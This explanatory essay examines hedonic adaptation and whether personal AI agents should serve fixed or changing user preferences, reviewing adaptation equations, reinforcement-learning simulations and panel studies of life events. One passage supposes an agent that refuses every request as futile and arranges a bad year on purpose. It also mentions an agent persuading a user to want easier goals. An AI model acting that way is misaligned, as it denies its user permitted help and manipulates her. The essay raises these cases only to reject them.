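# Hedonic Adaptation and Whether AI Should Aim at Fixed or Changing Human Preferences

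## Hedonic adaptation and the choice between fixed and changing targets

Hedonic adaptation is the fading over time of the emotional effect of a lasting good or bad change. Someone who gets a raise or loses the full use of a knee feels it sharply for a while, but the feeling fades even though the raise or the injury remains. "Hedonic" here covers everything from the pleasant to the unpleasant, as it does in Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz's preface to a book that set out to announce a field of hedonic psychology, though people often use the word for pleasure alone.

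Psychologists have mostly studied adaptation as a fact about happiness, but it is also a problem for anyone who builds an AI system to serve one person for years. The system needs some working idea of what the person wants, and because of adaptation, getting what she wants may not leave her feeling any better.

Suppose a woman lets a personal AI agent manage her work, home and money for ten years, with access to her email, calendar and bank accounts so it can act for her. In the second year she asks for a larger house. The agent rearranges her savings, finds a place with a study and a garden, secures the mortgage and books the movers. Before the move she rated her life 7 out of 10. In her first month in the new house she rates it 8. A year later she rates it 7 again, and her housing costs a third more than before the move.

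What should the agent conclude? Quite different answers fit the same numbers:

- She was wrong about what she wanted, and the agent should treat her next big request with more suspicion.
- The house is doing its job and she has stopped noticing it. Moving back would make her miserable, so the agent should leave things alone.
- She has got used to this much space and now needs more, so the agent should start looking again.
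- The house did raise her score, and something else (a longer commute, a bad year at work) pulled it back down.
- She wanted the house for a reason that has little to do with her mood, such as having room for her mother to move in. In that case the agent is watching the wrong number.

An agent that picks the wrong reading could sell a home she loves, or walk her up a ladder of ever larger mortgages.

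Products of roughly this kind went on sale in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, foresees agents that work "24/7 on your behalf" on careers, finances and home management, among other things. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says its rival assistants, Dots, can take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots required a $100-a-month plan until December and now come with the $20 plan. No member of the public has had either agent for a full year, so nobody has seen how one handles the second 7.

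### What "no happier" means

The woman gave her score of 7 when the agent asked about her life as a whole, so it measures life satisfaction, a person's overall judgment of how their life is going. Researchers distinguish this from momentary affect, which is how good or bad the person feels at a given time. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, count life satisfaction as the cognitive part of subjective well-being and affect as the emotional part. If the agent had messaged her at random moments and asked how she felt just then, her answers might have given a different picture of her well-being.

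Emotion and satisfaction can change in different directions. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) reports age trends from two large surveys, one in the Australian state of Victoria and one covering 42 nations. Over the same age range, positive and negative emotions both declined, while satisfaction with work and home rose. The surveys compared people of different ages, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between generations rather than ageing. Still, it is hard to explain if happiness is a single quantity. An agent that tracks only one of these measures therefore assumes a particular view of what serving a person means, quite possibly one that nobody chose.

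"Set point" and "adaptation level" are also easy to confuse. A set point is the level of well-being to which a person is said to return after a change. An adaptation level is the moving baseline against which a person feels something as a gain or a loss. In the example, the set point would be the 7, and the adaptation level would be the amount of house that seems ordinary to her, which rose after she moved.

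### The hedonic treadmill

The modern form of the idea that adaptation defeats the pursuit of happiness comes from Brickman and Campbell's *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (1971). They applied to pleasure and pain a theory that the psychologist Harry Helson had developed largely for perception, where it explained why the same weight feels heavy to one person and light to another. On their account, people feel pleasure when something is better than their current baseline and displeasure when it is worse, and each new experience shifts the baseline. After a good change, the baseline rises until the change no longer brings pleasure. People therefore need constant new improvements to stay pleased, which is why the process is compared to a treadmill.

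Brickman and Campbell's baseline included more than the person's own past. They proposed that people also compare one part of their life with the other parts, and themselves with the people around them. In Luhmann and Intelisano's example, a salary higher than last year's can still disappoint if colleagues earn more. Similarly, if the woman's new street is full of bigger houses, hers might feel small from the day she arrives, before she has had time to get used to it.

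Brickman and Campbell recognized that this was bad news. In passages that Luhmann and Intelisano quote, they called pleasure, as a goal, "an ever-receding illusion" and said the only way off the treadmill was "abandoning all evaluative judgments". They also inferred that a low baseline is an advantage because nearly everything is better by comparison, and so "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", provided the adult occasionally remembers it.

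If people adapt to any change in their circumstances, no government policy on incomes or housing can make a population lastingly happier. Three years later the economist Richard Easterlin observed that national happiness stayed level while incomes rose, and many took this as support for the theory. Diener and colleagues show how strange the full claim is by asking the reader to imagine a friendless, diseased beggar who is as happy as a healthy billionaire with many close relationships. They also explain that, on this theory, people keep striving because they always expect the next goal to bring lasting happiness, and by the time it has failed to, they are already pursuing another.

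A personal agent that took the theory literally would have grounds to turn down every request as futile. It might occasionally arrange a mediocre year so that ordinary years felt good by contrast. Hardly anyone would keep such an agent, which seems like decent evidence that people want more from an assistant than experiences that exceed their baseline.

It matters whether adaptation is partial or complete. "Hedonic adaptation" means only that a change's effect on happiness fades, perhaps partway. "Hedonic treadmill" means that the effect fades completely, so that no change makes people lastingly happier or unhappier. A 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims made the treadmill claim famous, but psychologists have since retreated from it. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, in the 2000s, studies that followed the same people through events such as divorce and unemployment convinced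 the field that lasting changes do happen, even though most people's well-being is fairly stable.

The idea of the set point also changed. In the original 1971 version, everyone drifts back to neutral. Diener and colleagues report that most people are above neutral most of the time, that set points differ between people, partly because of inborn temperament, and that one person may have separate set points for feelings and for life satisfaction. A woman who settles at 7 fits this revised account much better than the original.

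*How not to buy happiness*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, takes a middle position on money. It accepts that people appear to adapt quickly to across-the-board increases in wealth, but maintains that more wealth would still be good if people spent it in certain ways. The agent could therefore also consider that the woman may have had good reason to want to spend the money, and that a house may have been the wrong thing to spend it on.

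### How an AI system gets its target

Economists and AI researchers commonly use "preference" to mean a ranking of options. The woman prefers the larger house to her old flat if she would choose it when both were available. Because a preference in this sense describes what she would choose rather than how she feels, she can get the house she prefers and end up no happier once her feelings adapt to it.

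An AI system can't work directly from a ranking in a person's head, so developers usually give it a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and train the system to make that number as large as possible. For chess, the rule can simply score wins high and losses low. Nobody knows how to write down the rule for running a person's life well, so developers learn one from people instead. They have a model produce two answers to the same request and ask a person which is better. After collecting many of these comparisons, they train a second model to predict them. This is called a reward model, meaning a reward function learned from people's ratings or choices. It can score an answer that no person has judged, and the score estimates how much the raters would have liked it. The developers then repeatedly have the first model write answers, score them with the reward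 model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A rater typically judges an answer soon after reading it. If the rater prefers "I found you a larger house" to "are you sure you want one?", that verdict is evidence of what people want to hear on the day, but not of how the buyer will feel a year into the mortgage. The usual mathematics also treats every verdict as evidence of one unchanging set of preferences, an assumption that several researchers have criticized.

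A personal agent can also draw on what it remembers about its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain that a user who texts her dot reaches the same memory as in the app. An agent's information about what its user wants can therefore be stored both in general habits it learned from strangers' judgments during training and in notes about her. Either can become outdated, but the notes are far easier to correct because changing them doesn't require retraining a model.

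### Two policies for ten years

One way to run the agent is one-shot value satisfaction, in which it learns once what the woman values and then optimizes for that without asking again. She might spend the first month answering long questionnaires while the agent studies her past spending and her messages. It then settles on a description of what she cares about and works to it for the decade. The agent can still learn about the world, so it refinances if interest rates fall and looks for another school if one closes. The description can even contain conditions, such as "when the children leave, I'd like somewhere smaller". The policy is one-shot because nothing she says or does in year six can alter what counts as success.

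A fixed target is rigid, but that rigidity has some appeal. A mortgage or a pension only pays off if the person sticks with it. People also ask for things in bad weeks that they would later be glad to have been refused. And an agent that can't change its target has nothing to gain by persuading someone to want something easier to deliver.

Under iterative value satisfaction, the agent takes a partial step, observes, asks again, and revises the target before continuing. It might rent the larger house for a year before buying, ask her how she uses the rooms, learn that she works in the kitchen and misses her old neighbours, and drop "more space" from its aims. This agent can recover from a bad first guess, which is a large advantage when that guess covers ten years. But it takes more of her attention and relies heavily on what she says at each check-in, including a 7 that may only mean she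 has adapted.

The two labels mark the ends of a range and aren't names of established schools. An agent that reopened the question every five years would fall somewhere in the middle.

### What "iterative" can mean

Part of the appeal of the step-by-step approach comes from a word that covers several different practices.

An agent can deliver a fixed good in stages. The woman wants a bigger home with a garden, and over six years the agent adds a new study, then the garden, then another bedroom, without changing its aim. If pleasure comes from improvement over a baseline and then fades, spacing out the improvements could plausibly give her more enjoyment from the same budget, so a treadmill theorist would have good reason to recommend it. A one-shot agent could do this too, because the schedule is part of the plan.

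An agent can also keep a fixed target and measure it repeatedly. Suppose the target is her satisfaction with her life, and the agent asks her for a score every January. When the score drops, the agent tries something else. Unlike the strict one-shot policy, which never asks again, this approach lets the agent improve its estimates and its choice of means while pursuing the same target. Adaptation causes a problem for this approach, because her score can fall back to 7 even though the house is as useful to her as before. An agent that treats every drop as a fault to repair will keep buying things.

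Revising the target changes what counts as success. In year four she tells the agent that she has stopped caring about space and wants to live near her sister, even in a small flat. The agent replaces "more space" with "near her sister" in its objective, and a plan that would have scored well the year before now scores badly. A one-shot policy rules out this revision on principle. Allowing it raises the hard questions of whether her later self has the authority to overrule her earlier one, and whether the agent helped change her mind.

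Evidence that pleasures fade supports these practices to very different degrees. It is a fairly direct reason to stage deliveries. It is also a reason to measure again and to interpret the result with caution. It is not a reason to revise the target unless her fading pleasure also shows that she values the house less. A rating alone doesn't show this, because a woman who would be miserable to lose the house can report the same 7 as one who wishes she had never bought it.

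## How a moving baseline changes what a gain is worth

The case for giving the woman her new house a room at a time depends on how fast her baseline moves and on whether a gain twice as large feels twice as good. Psychologists and economists have described both with equations simple enough to work through by hand.

### The adaptation-level equations

Harry Helson, whose theory Brickman and Campbell borrowed, treated the baseline as an average of everything a person had experienced. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, object that on this view a fancy dinner last year counts for as much as one last week. They set out a formula, already in wide use when they wrote, that gives recent experience more weight:

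AL(t) = a × X(t−1) + (1 − a) × AL(t−1)

X is how good the person's circumstances are, and t counts periods, which can be days or years. AL(t) is the adaptation level in the current period, X(t−1) is how good things were in the period before, and AL(t−1) is the adaptation level in the period before. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. If a is 1, the baseline is simply whatever the person had last time. If a is 0, it never moves. At 0.5 it closes half the distance to last period's circumstances. (Some researchers use a larger a for gains than for losses, because people seem to get used to improvements faster.)

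A second equation converts circumstances into feeling:

u(t) = c + f(X(t) − AL(t))

Here u is how good the person feels, and f converts the gap between circumstances and baseline into a feeling. The constant c is the part of the feeling that doesn't depend on comparison, which Frederick and Loewenstein include because an average pizza still tastes good. An exam grade has a much smaller c, so a mark only slightly below what a student is used to can make her unhappy.

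They illustrate the model with a week of encyclopedia sales. From Monday to Sunday, a salesman sells 3, 5, 12, 4, 5, 5 and 5. His baseline starts at 3, a is 0.5, c is zero, and his feeling equals the day's sales minus his baseline. On Tuesday, selling 5 feels like +2. On Friday, selling 5 feels like −1, because Wednesday's 12 raised his baseline, which has only fallen back to 6. By Sunday, selling 5 feels like −0.25.

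### Getting used to a house, or ceasing to care about houses

In these examples the feeling fades because AL catches up with X. It can also fade because f flattens, so that a gap of any size produces less feeling. Frederick and Loewenstein call this desensitization. Armenta, Jacobs Bao and colleagues (2014), in *Is Lasting Change Possible*, don't count it as hedonic adaptation. It leads to different behaviour than a shift in AL does.

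Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a new prisoner in a seven-foot cell. At first he is so far below what he's used to that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. Once his baseline has dropped, he is less miserable but wants the nine-foot cell much more, because feelings respond most strongly to differences close to the baseline. If he had become desensitized instead, he would also be less miserable, but he would care even less than before which cell he had.

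The woman could give her house a 7 because her baseline has risen or because she has become desensitized. If her baseline has risen, she would notice an extra room and hate to lose one. If she has become desensitized, neither change would matter much to her. The agent could learn a good deal about which explanation is right by asking how she would feel about a slightly larger or smaller house.

### Does it pay to deliver in stages?

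In an example with invented numbers, the woman's circumstances rise from 0 to 10 and stay there, a is 0.5, c is zero, and f is linear, so that what she feels equals the gap between her circumstances and her baseline. In the first year her baseline is still 0 and she feels 10. In the second year it is 5 and she feels 5. Then she feels 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total over all the years approaches 20.

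Now suppose the agent improves things by 5, waits until she's used to it, and adds the other 5. Each step gives her 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, which adds up to 10. The two steps together give her 20 again, so adaptation alone gives the agent no reason to deliver the improvement in stages.

Rearranging the first equation explains why. Each year the baseline rises by a times the gap, so with a linear f and c at zero, her feeling in any year is that year's rise in the baseline divided by a. On every schedule the baseline ends up 10 higher, so her feelings add up to 10 divided by 0.5, which is 20. The same arithmetic shows that temporary treats add nothing to the long-run total. The letdown after the salesman's big Wednesday exactly cancels the pleasure it gave him. The arithmetic also reproduces the treadmill, since to feel 2 every year the woman would need her circumstances to improve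 by 1 every year, forever.

Staging starts to pay only when f bends. Frederick and Loewenstein draw f as the S-shaped curve from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. The curve is steep near the baseline and flatter further away, a property known as diminishing sensitivity. A square root is a simple stand-in for the half of the curve that covers gains. With it, a step of 10 feels like 3.2 in the first year, and a step of 5 feels like 2.2, well over half as much. The long-run totals now depend on the schedule, provided the steps are far enough apart for each to fade before the next:

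| Rule for f | One step of 10 | Two steps of 5 | Ten steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Square root | 10.8 | 15.3 | 34.1 |
| Logarithm of (1 + gap) | 7.3 | 9.8 | 15.6 |

Only comparisons along a row mean anything, because each rule measures feeling on its own scale.

The square root greatly overvalues tiny steps. Its slope at zero is infinite, so a hundred steps of 0.1 would total 108, and the agent could increase the total pleasure without limit by making the steps smaller. People don't enjoy a house ten times as much because they get it in a hundred instalments. The logarithm also has diminishing sensitivity, but its slope at zero is finite, so the total can never exceed 20, however small the steps.

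The large totals also take a long time to reach, since ten well-spaced steps don't fit into ten years. If the agent improves her circumstances by 1 every year for a decade, the square-root total is 13.4 rather than 34.1, because she is still enjoying one step when the next arrives. Over the same decade, a single step of 10 at the start gives 10.5, and two steps five years apart give 12.7.

Part of the benefit may never fade. The full house might be worth an extra 2 points every year because her mother can live with her and the study has a door that shuts. If half the house brings half of that, delivering everything at once yields 20 lasting points over ten years, while holding back half for five years yields 15. The delay loses her 5 points, more than the 2.2 she gains from the extra thrill of splitting the improvement into two steps. With the other numbers unchanged, staging is better only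 if the lasting part is worth less than about 0.9 points a year, a little over a quarter of what she feels from the whole improvement in its first year. An agent deciding whether to stage a gain therefore needs to know how much of the benefit lasts, which people may well find hard to report because they have stopped noticing the lasting part.

A person's real baseline is less orderly than AL(t). Frederick and Loewenstein cite the memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their wealth fleeing the 1917 revolution and apparently felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing everything with what they had once owned. By contrast, a Christmas bonus probably doesn't make January's ordinary salary disappointing. The baseline can also move before an event happens. Prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating, which suggests they have begun adapting to a freedom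 they don't yet have. An agent that promised the house a year in advance might use up some of the pleasure before moving day.

*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues more broadly that researchers have modelled adaptation too closely on the senses. Judgment, coping strategies and a person's surroundings all contribute, so "adaptation" covers many processes. The equations are useful for checking whether an argument about timing is consistent, but much less useful for predicting how a particular woman will feel in year six.

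### Mood and surprise

Researchers have tested something close to these equations over minutes rather than years. In 2014 the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and three colleagues had people choose between sure rewards and gambles and asked them every few rounds how happy they were. Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness* reports that the team repeated the result with 18,420 players of a smartphone app.

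*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives the equation. It starts from a personal baseline and adds weighted sums of three quantities: the sure rewards a player took, the average return of the gambles she chose, and her reward prediction errors, which are the differences between what each gamble paid and its average return. A "forgetting factor" gives recent rounds more weight. The prediction error plays the same role as X − AL, except that its baseline is what the player had reason to expect rather than what she was used to. According to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, a preregistered replication in 2021 mostly confirmed the findings.

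It is less clear that the data favour expectations over plain winnings. Rutledge (2018), in *A computational and neural model for mood dynamics*, says that past rewards and expectations together explain happiness in the task and that earnings don't. But Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, fitted several rules to the smartphone data. Predictions from Rutledge's equation had an average correlation of 0.60 with reported happiness, compared with 0.59 for a rule in which happiness follows accumulated reward. They call the comparison inconclusive and note that the expected reward in the game was close to zero. A reward in the game was therefore nearly the same as a better-than-expected reward.

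Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the possibilities better by having 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed a random prize for each car, but players had to learn from experience which car tended to win. How surprising a win or loss was, given the chance players had assigned to it, predicted their happiness better than surprise about the amount of money did. This changes the 2014 picture quite a bit, because the surprises that affected people's mood were those that taught them something about the cars.

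All of this evidence concerns momentary feelings during a game. It makes a moving baseline more believable for mood, but an agent can learn little from it about how someone will judge her life after a year in a new house.

### Why a mind might work this way

Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that adaptation protects people, since constant fear or stress can damage the body. It also keeps them alert to change. For example, someone whose eyes have adjusted to a dim auditorium can notice when one bulb among hundreds burns out. Bad conditions that persist are often ones nobody can change, so getting used to them frees effort for problems people can do something about.

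These suggestions are plausible but hard to test on people. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tried out a related idea on simulated learners. They gave each one an internal reward with three parts:

internal reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

The reward from the task itself is r. Q is the reward the learner has come to expect from that action in that place, so r − Q shrinks as expectations catch up with r. ρ (rho) is an aspiration level, and the weights w set how much each part counts. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level that led learners to collect the most r, and judged every learner by r alone.

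Most of the learners lived on a small grid of squares with walls, poison, traps and one square of food. In the simplest version, those that learned from r alone collected an average of 1,322 units of food reward, and those that learned only from r − ρ collected 2,097. When learners were sent to a random square after reaching the food, the two groups collected 383 and 772, respectively. The gap was widest when the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. Learners using r alone collected 840, while those using a combination of expectation and aspiration collected 2,846.

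With an aspiration of 0.9, the learner gets an internal reward of −0.9 for standing on an empty square. Squares it hasn't tried still count as zero, so it explores them. A learner rewarded only for food gets nothing from an empty square and wanders more or less at random until it finds food.

Expectations become useful when the food moves. In a four-square version of the task, a learner driven by r alone eventually values the food square at 100 and takes a long time to give up on it once the food has gone. With expectations and aspirations included, the value settles at about 1, and the learner soon looks elsewhere.

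The part of the formula that most resembles hedonic adaptation, r − Q, helped little on its own in a stable world. It scored 1,447 against 1,322 in the simplest grid, and 385 against 383 in the version with random restarts. Most of the improvement came from comparison with a fixed aspiration. The simulations therefore support adaptation mainly as a way to cope with a changing world or to restrain aspirations that have grown too high.

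When Dubey and colleagues set the aspiration level, ρ, too high, the learner came to assign very low values to every square it visited and settled into poor habits. In one larger grid, where each meal sent the learner back to the start, even a very low fixed aspiration eventually gave the starting squares such low values that the learner took needless detours on its way to the food. Adding the expectation term or lowering the aspiration partway through helped.

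Comparison also didn't help when the options were too alike. When ten slot machines paid almost the same, learners with aspirations earned about as much as those without, roughly 4,790, but their internal reward was lower throughout. If internal reward stands for happiness, aspirations made these learners less happy without increasing what they earned.

The learners with aspirations were compared with learners that explored mostly by chance, but engineers can also make a learner explore without using dissatisfaction. On the standard slot-machine task, an established method that deliberately tries uncertain options earned 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best learner with aspirations, although the established method did worse after the payoffs suddenly changed.

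Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, applies the same kind of reasoning to the choice of goals. Let V be the reward that a learner can really expect from pursuing a goal, and V̂ its own current estimate of that reward. Gershman proposes that it should choose goals by their expected prediction error:

U = V − V̂

A goal worth more than the learner has come to expect has a high U. Once the learner knows the way and predicts the reward correctly, V̂ equals V and U is zero. The goal then stops attracting the learner, even though V hasn't changed and reaching the goal is worth as much as before. In his example, someone who has solved a maze has no interest in standing at the exit to relive the victory, but a learner that maximized V would stay there if it could.

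Daswani and Leike had earlier proved a similar result. They define a learner's happiness as its prediction error, leaving aside whether it feels anything, and show that a learner who knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero.

Gershman also offers a milder version, αV + (1 − α)U, in which a fully familiar goal keeps a fraction α of its value, or 30% if α is 0.3. Like c in the earlier equations, α preserves part of the attraction after full adaptation. He acknowledges that the proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm and that experiments still need to test whether it can predict which goals people choose.

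Work of this kind can show that a moving baseline would help certain learners in certain environments, but not that evolution gave people one for that reason, or that a number inside a program behaves like a feeling. Dubey and colleagues set their learners' aspiration level themselves and left out other people, so the learners had no neighbours to compare themselves with. They urge caution about applying the results to real life. Still, if human restlessness works something like this, the woman could feel restless in a house that suits her well.

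### Slowing adaptation down

If part of the benefit fades, the agent might try to slow the fading instead of buying something new. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky's Hedonic Adaptation Prevention model, which they test in *The challenge of staying happier*, describes how this could work. After a good change, the events it brings produce fewer and weaker good feelings over time. Meanwhile the person's aspirations rise, so events that used to please her no longer suffice. Luhmann and Intelisano compare the weakening emotions to desensitization and the rising aspirations to a shifting adaptation level. Armenta and colleagues, including Sheldon and Lyubomirsky, give the example of a woman whose husband starts washing the dishes every day. She comes to expect it, and soon he has to vacuum too to delight her as much.

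In the model, variety sustains good feelings and slows the rise in aspirations. Appreciation, meaning continued attention to what is good about the change, also holds aspirations down. Armenta and colleagues suggest that a new homeowner who enjoys neighbourhood walks and block parties won't feel the need to move somewhere better. A couch offers much less variety, because after a few weeks there is nothing new to discover about it.

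Sheldon and Lyubomirsky followed people after a recent positive change in their lives. Six weeks later, people reported higher well-being if the change still brought them good events and emotions, and lower well-being if their aspirations had risen. Those with more varied experiences, or more appreciation, tended to have lower aspirations. These are correlations, and people who are already happy may find more variety and more to appreciate. Experiments give some support for variety. People randomly assigned to vary their acts of kindness kept their boost in happiness better than people who repeated the same ones. Armenta and colleagues say that the model needs many more experiments, along with measures that don't rely on self-reports. They also mention studies in which high aspirations were unrelated to well-being and did harm only when people could no longer fulfil them.

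This suggests that before the agent looks for a fourth bedroom, it could try something cheaper, such as helping her invite the neighbours round or plan a different use for the garden each season. Armenta and colleagues recommend trying to enjoy what one has again before replacing it, but they don't want people to stop aspiring or to stay in a situation that has nothing more to give. They admit that nobody yet knows how to tell when a situation has reached that point.

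## What people adapt to: evidence on gains and losses

How much a change's effect on happiness fades, and how quickly, depends a lot on the kind of change. The most famous study on the subject left many people with the impression that the kind of change hardly matters. In 1978 Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 accident victims with paralysis, and 22 controls who had not recently been through a major change. The winners weren't significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy than either group, but their average rating was still above the middle of the scale, so they were happier than "might have been expected".

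Luhmann and Intelisano explain that these results can't support the claim that people adapt completely, because the groups were so small that only a large difference would have stood out from the ordinary variation between people. If winning had made people happier by half a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), a study of this size would have had a bit less than a 40% chance of detecting it.

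The accident victims were 0.75 SD less happy than the controls. If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the controls were happier than the average victim. Oddly, the study became the standard illustration of complete adaptation despite this result.

Brickman and his colleagues also measured everyone only once, after the event, so nobody knows how happy the accident victims had been before. The accident lowered their happiness by more than 0.75 SD if they had been unusually active and cheerful, and by less if they had already been unhappy.

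### Before, after, and compared with whom

Simple comparisons of married and single people tend to overstate how much marriage raises happiness, because happier people are more likely to marry in the first place. *The Prospective Effect of Life Satisfaction on Life Events* (Luhmann, Lucas and colleagues, 2013) found in three national surveys that more satisfied people were more likely to marry and have children later, and less likely to separate, lose a job or move house. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, socioeconomic status and personality.

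Panel surveys question the same people year after year, so researchers can see how satisfied each person was before a major life event. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked people about their life satisfaction every year since 1984, and many of them have married, lost jobs or lost a spouse in that time.

Without this kind of tracking, researchers can easily conclude too much. In 1996, Suh, Diener and Fujita found that only events from the past three months predicted people's well-being, and inferred that most events lose their impact within that time. But as Luhmann and Intelisano point out, they hadn't tracked anyone's well-being from before an event to after it, so they couldn't tell whether well-being had returned to its earlier level.

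Even with panel data, researchers must choose which period before an event to use as the baseline. Luhmann told Science 2.0 that "in the period before marriage, well-being goes way up". A researcher who began measuring a month before the wedding would mistake this peak for the couple's normal level and conclude that marriage makes people less happy.

Life satisfaction, by contrast, tends to fall in the years before a divorce. *Trajectories of life satisfaction before, upon, and after divorce* (2019) compares 787 people who divorced with 1,629 matched people who didn't, starting from the year they married. The divorcees' satisfaction declined gradually for years, dropped suddenly in the year of the divorce, and then gradually rose. Their recovery looks more complete when measured against the year before the divorce than against the year of the wedding. The woman's 7 before she moved house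 could likewise be too high a baseline if she was already excited about the new place, or too low if she had come to hate the old one.

A control group can change the conclusion. Yap, Anusic and Lucas (2012), whose work Luhmann and Intelisano describe, confirmed that people's satisfaction returns to its earlier level after they marry. But they also found that satisfaction fell over the same years among similar people who stayed single, as it tends to at that age, so marriage had kept people more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

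Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man rates his life 7.0 before his marriage, 7.4 around the wedding and 7.0 five years later. This looks like complete adaptation, but if similar men who stayed single went from 7.0 to 6.8, he has a lasting gain of 0.2. The woman's second 7 might hide a similar gain. Her agent can't observe how she would have rated her life had she stayed in the flat, so it would have to estimate this from people like her.

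Matching has limits too, because researchers can match people only on things they have measured. They may also attribute a change to the wrong event. *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles* uses panel data from Britain and Germany to examine whether couples who move in together become more satisfied if they marry. One year after moving in, people who married were 0.23 SD more satisfied than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant two years after, or in any of the earlier years. Some of what looks like an effect of marriage may come from finding a partner and living with them.

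A control group doesn't make up for missing data from before the event either. Howard, Overall and Sibley (2022), in *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?*, compared New Zealanders who had been through a traumatic interpersonal event, a job loss or a birth with matched controls, using more than 1,000 pairs for each. Over the next year, the two groups' life satisfaction, self-esteem, sense of meaning, belonging and gratitude changed by about the same amount. Howard, Overall and Sibley interpret this as resilience. But the events had already happened by the first survey, so someone whose life satisfaction fell sharply before that survey and stayed low would look as stable as someone whose satisfaction never fell. The categories were also very broad. "Job loss" included resigning, and "birth" included a close friend having a baby.

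### Family, work and health

*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) is the largest synthesis of before-and-after studies. It combines 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight events: marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth, unemployment, finding work again, retirement and relocation. The same events had very different effects on life satisfaction and on affect. For most events, the effects on life satisfaction were stronger and more consistent across samples. Whether people usually think of an event as desirable didn't explain its effects.

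The two measures diverge most clearly after childbirth. Luhmann and Intelisano report that they moved in opposite directions in this meta-analysis. A 2025 study by Tran and colleagues followed women from pregnancy through the first months after a birth. According to the University of Greifswald, a first child improved the mothers' mood and strengthened their sense of meaning, but their satisfaction with life and with their relationship fell. An agent that asked a new mother only about her life satisfaction might conclude that having the baby had made her worse off overall.

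A large Australian study of 18 events found similar splits. Inquirer's *Major life events have the biggest effect on well-being, says study* reports that marriage and retirement raised people's life satisfaction without improving their feelings. Moving house slightly lowered life satisfaction and made no difference to feelings. This is only a weak reason for the woman's agent to doubt that a move will make her happier, since the average includes people whose landlord sold the building or whose marriage had just ended.

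Indiana Public Media (2021) reports that, in the same study, marriage, childbirth and a major financial gain had the best effects, but the benefits had generally gone after two years. The worst effects came from events such as the death of a partner or child, a separation, a large financial loss or a health shock, and people generally returned to their original level of well-being after about four years.

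Other panel studies suggest that some losses last much longer. Luhmann and Intelisano review the evidence and conclude that people adapt within a few years to marriage, childbirth and divorce, and more slowly to the death of a spouse. Unemployment and disability cause more permanent changes. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* also lists divorce and widowhood among the lasting harms.

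Part of this disagreement comes from different analyses of the same German panel. Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011) summarise a series of studies by Lucas and colleagues in which people returned to baseline after marriage but never fully recovered from divorce, widowhood or unemployment. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues, including Lucas, looked at twenty years of the data and could not reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, childbirth or layoff. Failing to reject complete adaptation is weak evidence for it, because the data may also have been compatible with a modest permanent loss.

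Clark and colleagues found little sign that men adapt to unemployment, even with this generous test. Their result for layoffs differs, but a layoff is a single event, and many people who are laid off soon have another job. Someone still unemployed three years later faces the same problem every day. A disability is also a continuing problem, which may be why its effects last so long.

A newer paper, *Happiness and life events* (Dolan, 2024), complicates this. It reports on a German panel study of 40,121 people in which well-being fell most after the death of a partner or child, while the fall after unemployment was small and brief. The difference could come from who counts as unemployed. People who find another job within months will raise the average, so studies that include everyone who loses a job will show much more recovery than studies that follow only people who stay out of work.

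### Two trials of monthly cash

Money is easier to study than marriage because researchers can give it to people at random. Until recently, most of the evidence came from lotteries, and it is mixed. In Sweden, Lindqvist and colleagues studied people who had won $100,000 or more and found that each $100,000 raised long-term life satisfaction by only 0.034 standard deviations. A lottery prize is a single lump sum, but in two recent trials, researchers paid people every month for three years, which is much more like getting a raise.

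*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the American trial, in Texas and Illinois. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) describes the German one. Recipients in both were 21 to 40 years old when they joined and could spend the money however they liked.

| | Vivalt and colleagues (US) | Bohmann and colleagues (Germany) |
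|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month |
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes | 107 people on below-average incomes who lived alone |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1,580 people who got small sums for answering surveys |
| Rise in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Well-being during the payments | Higher in year one, level with controls in years two and three | Higher throughout, by 0.38 SD on average |
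| Saving | Little | More than a third of the money |
| Work | 4.1 percentage points fewer people in the labour market | No fall in participation |

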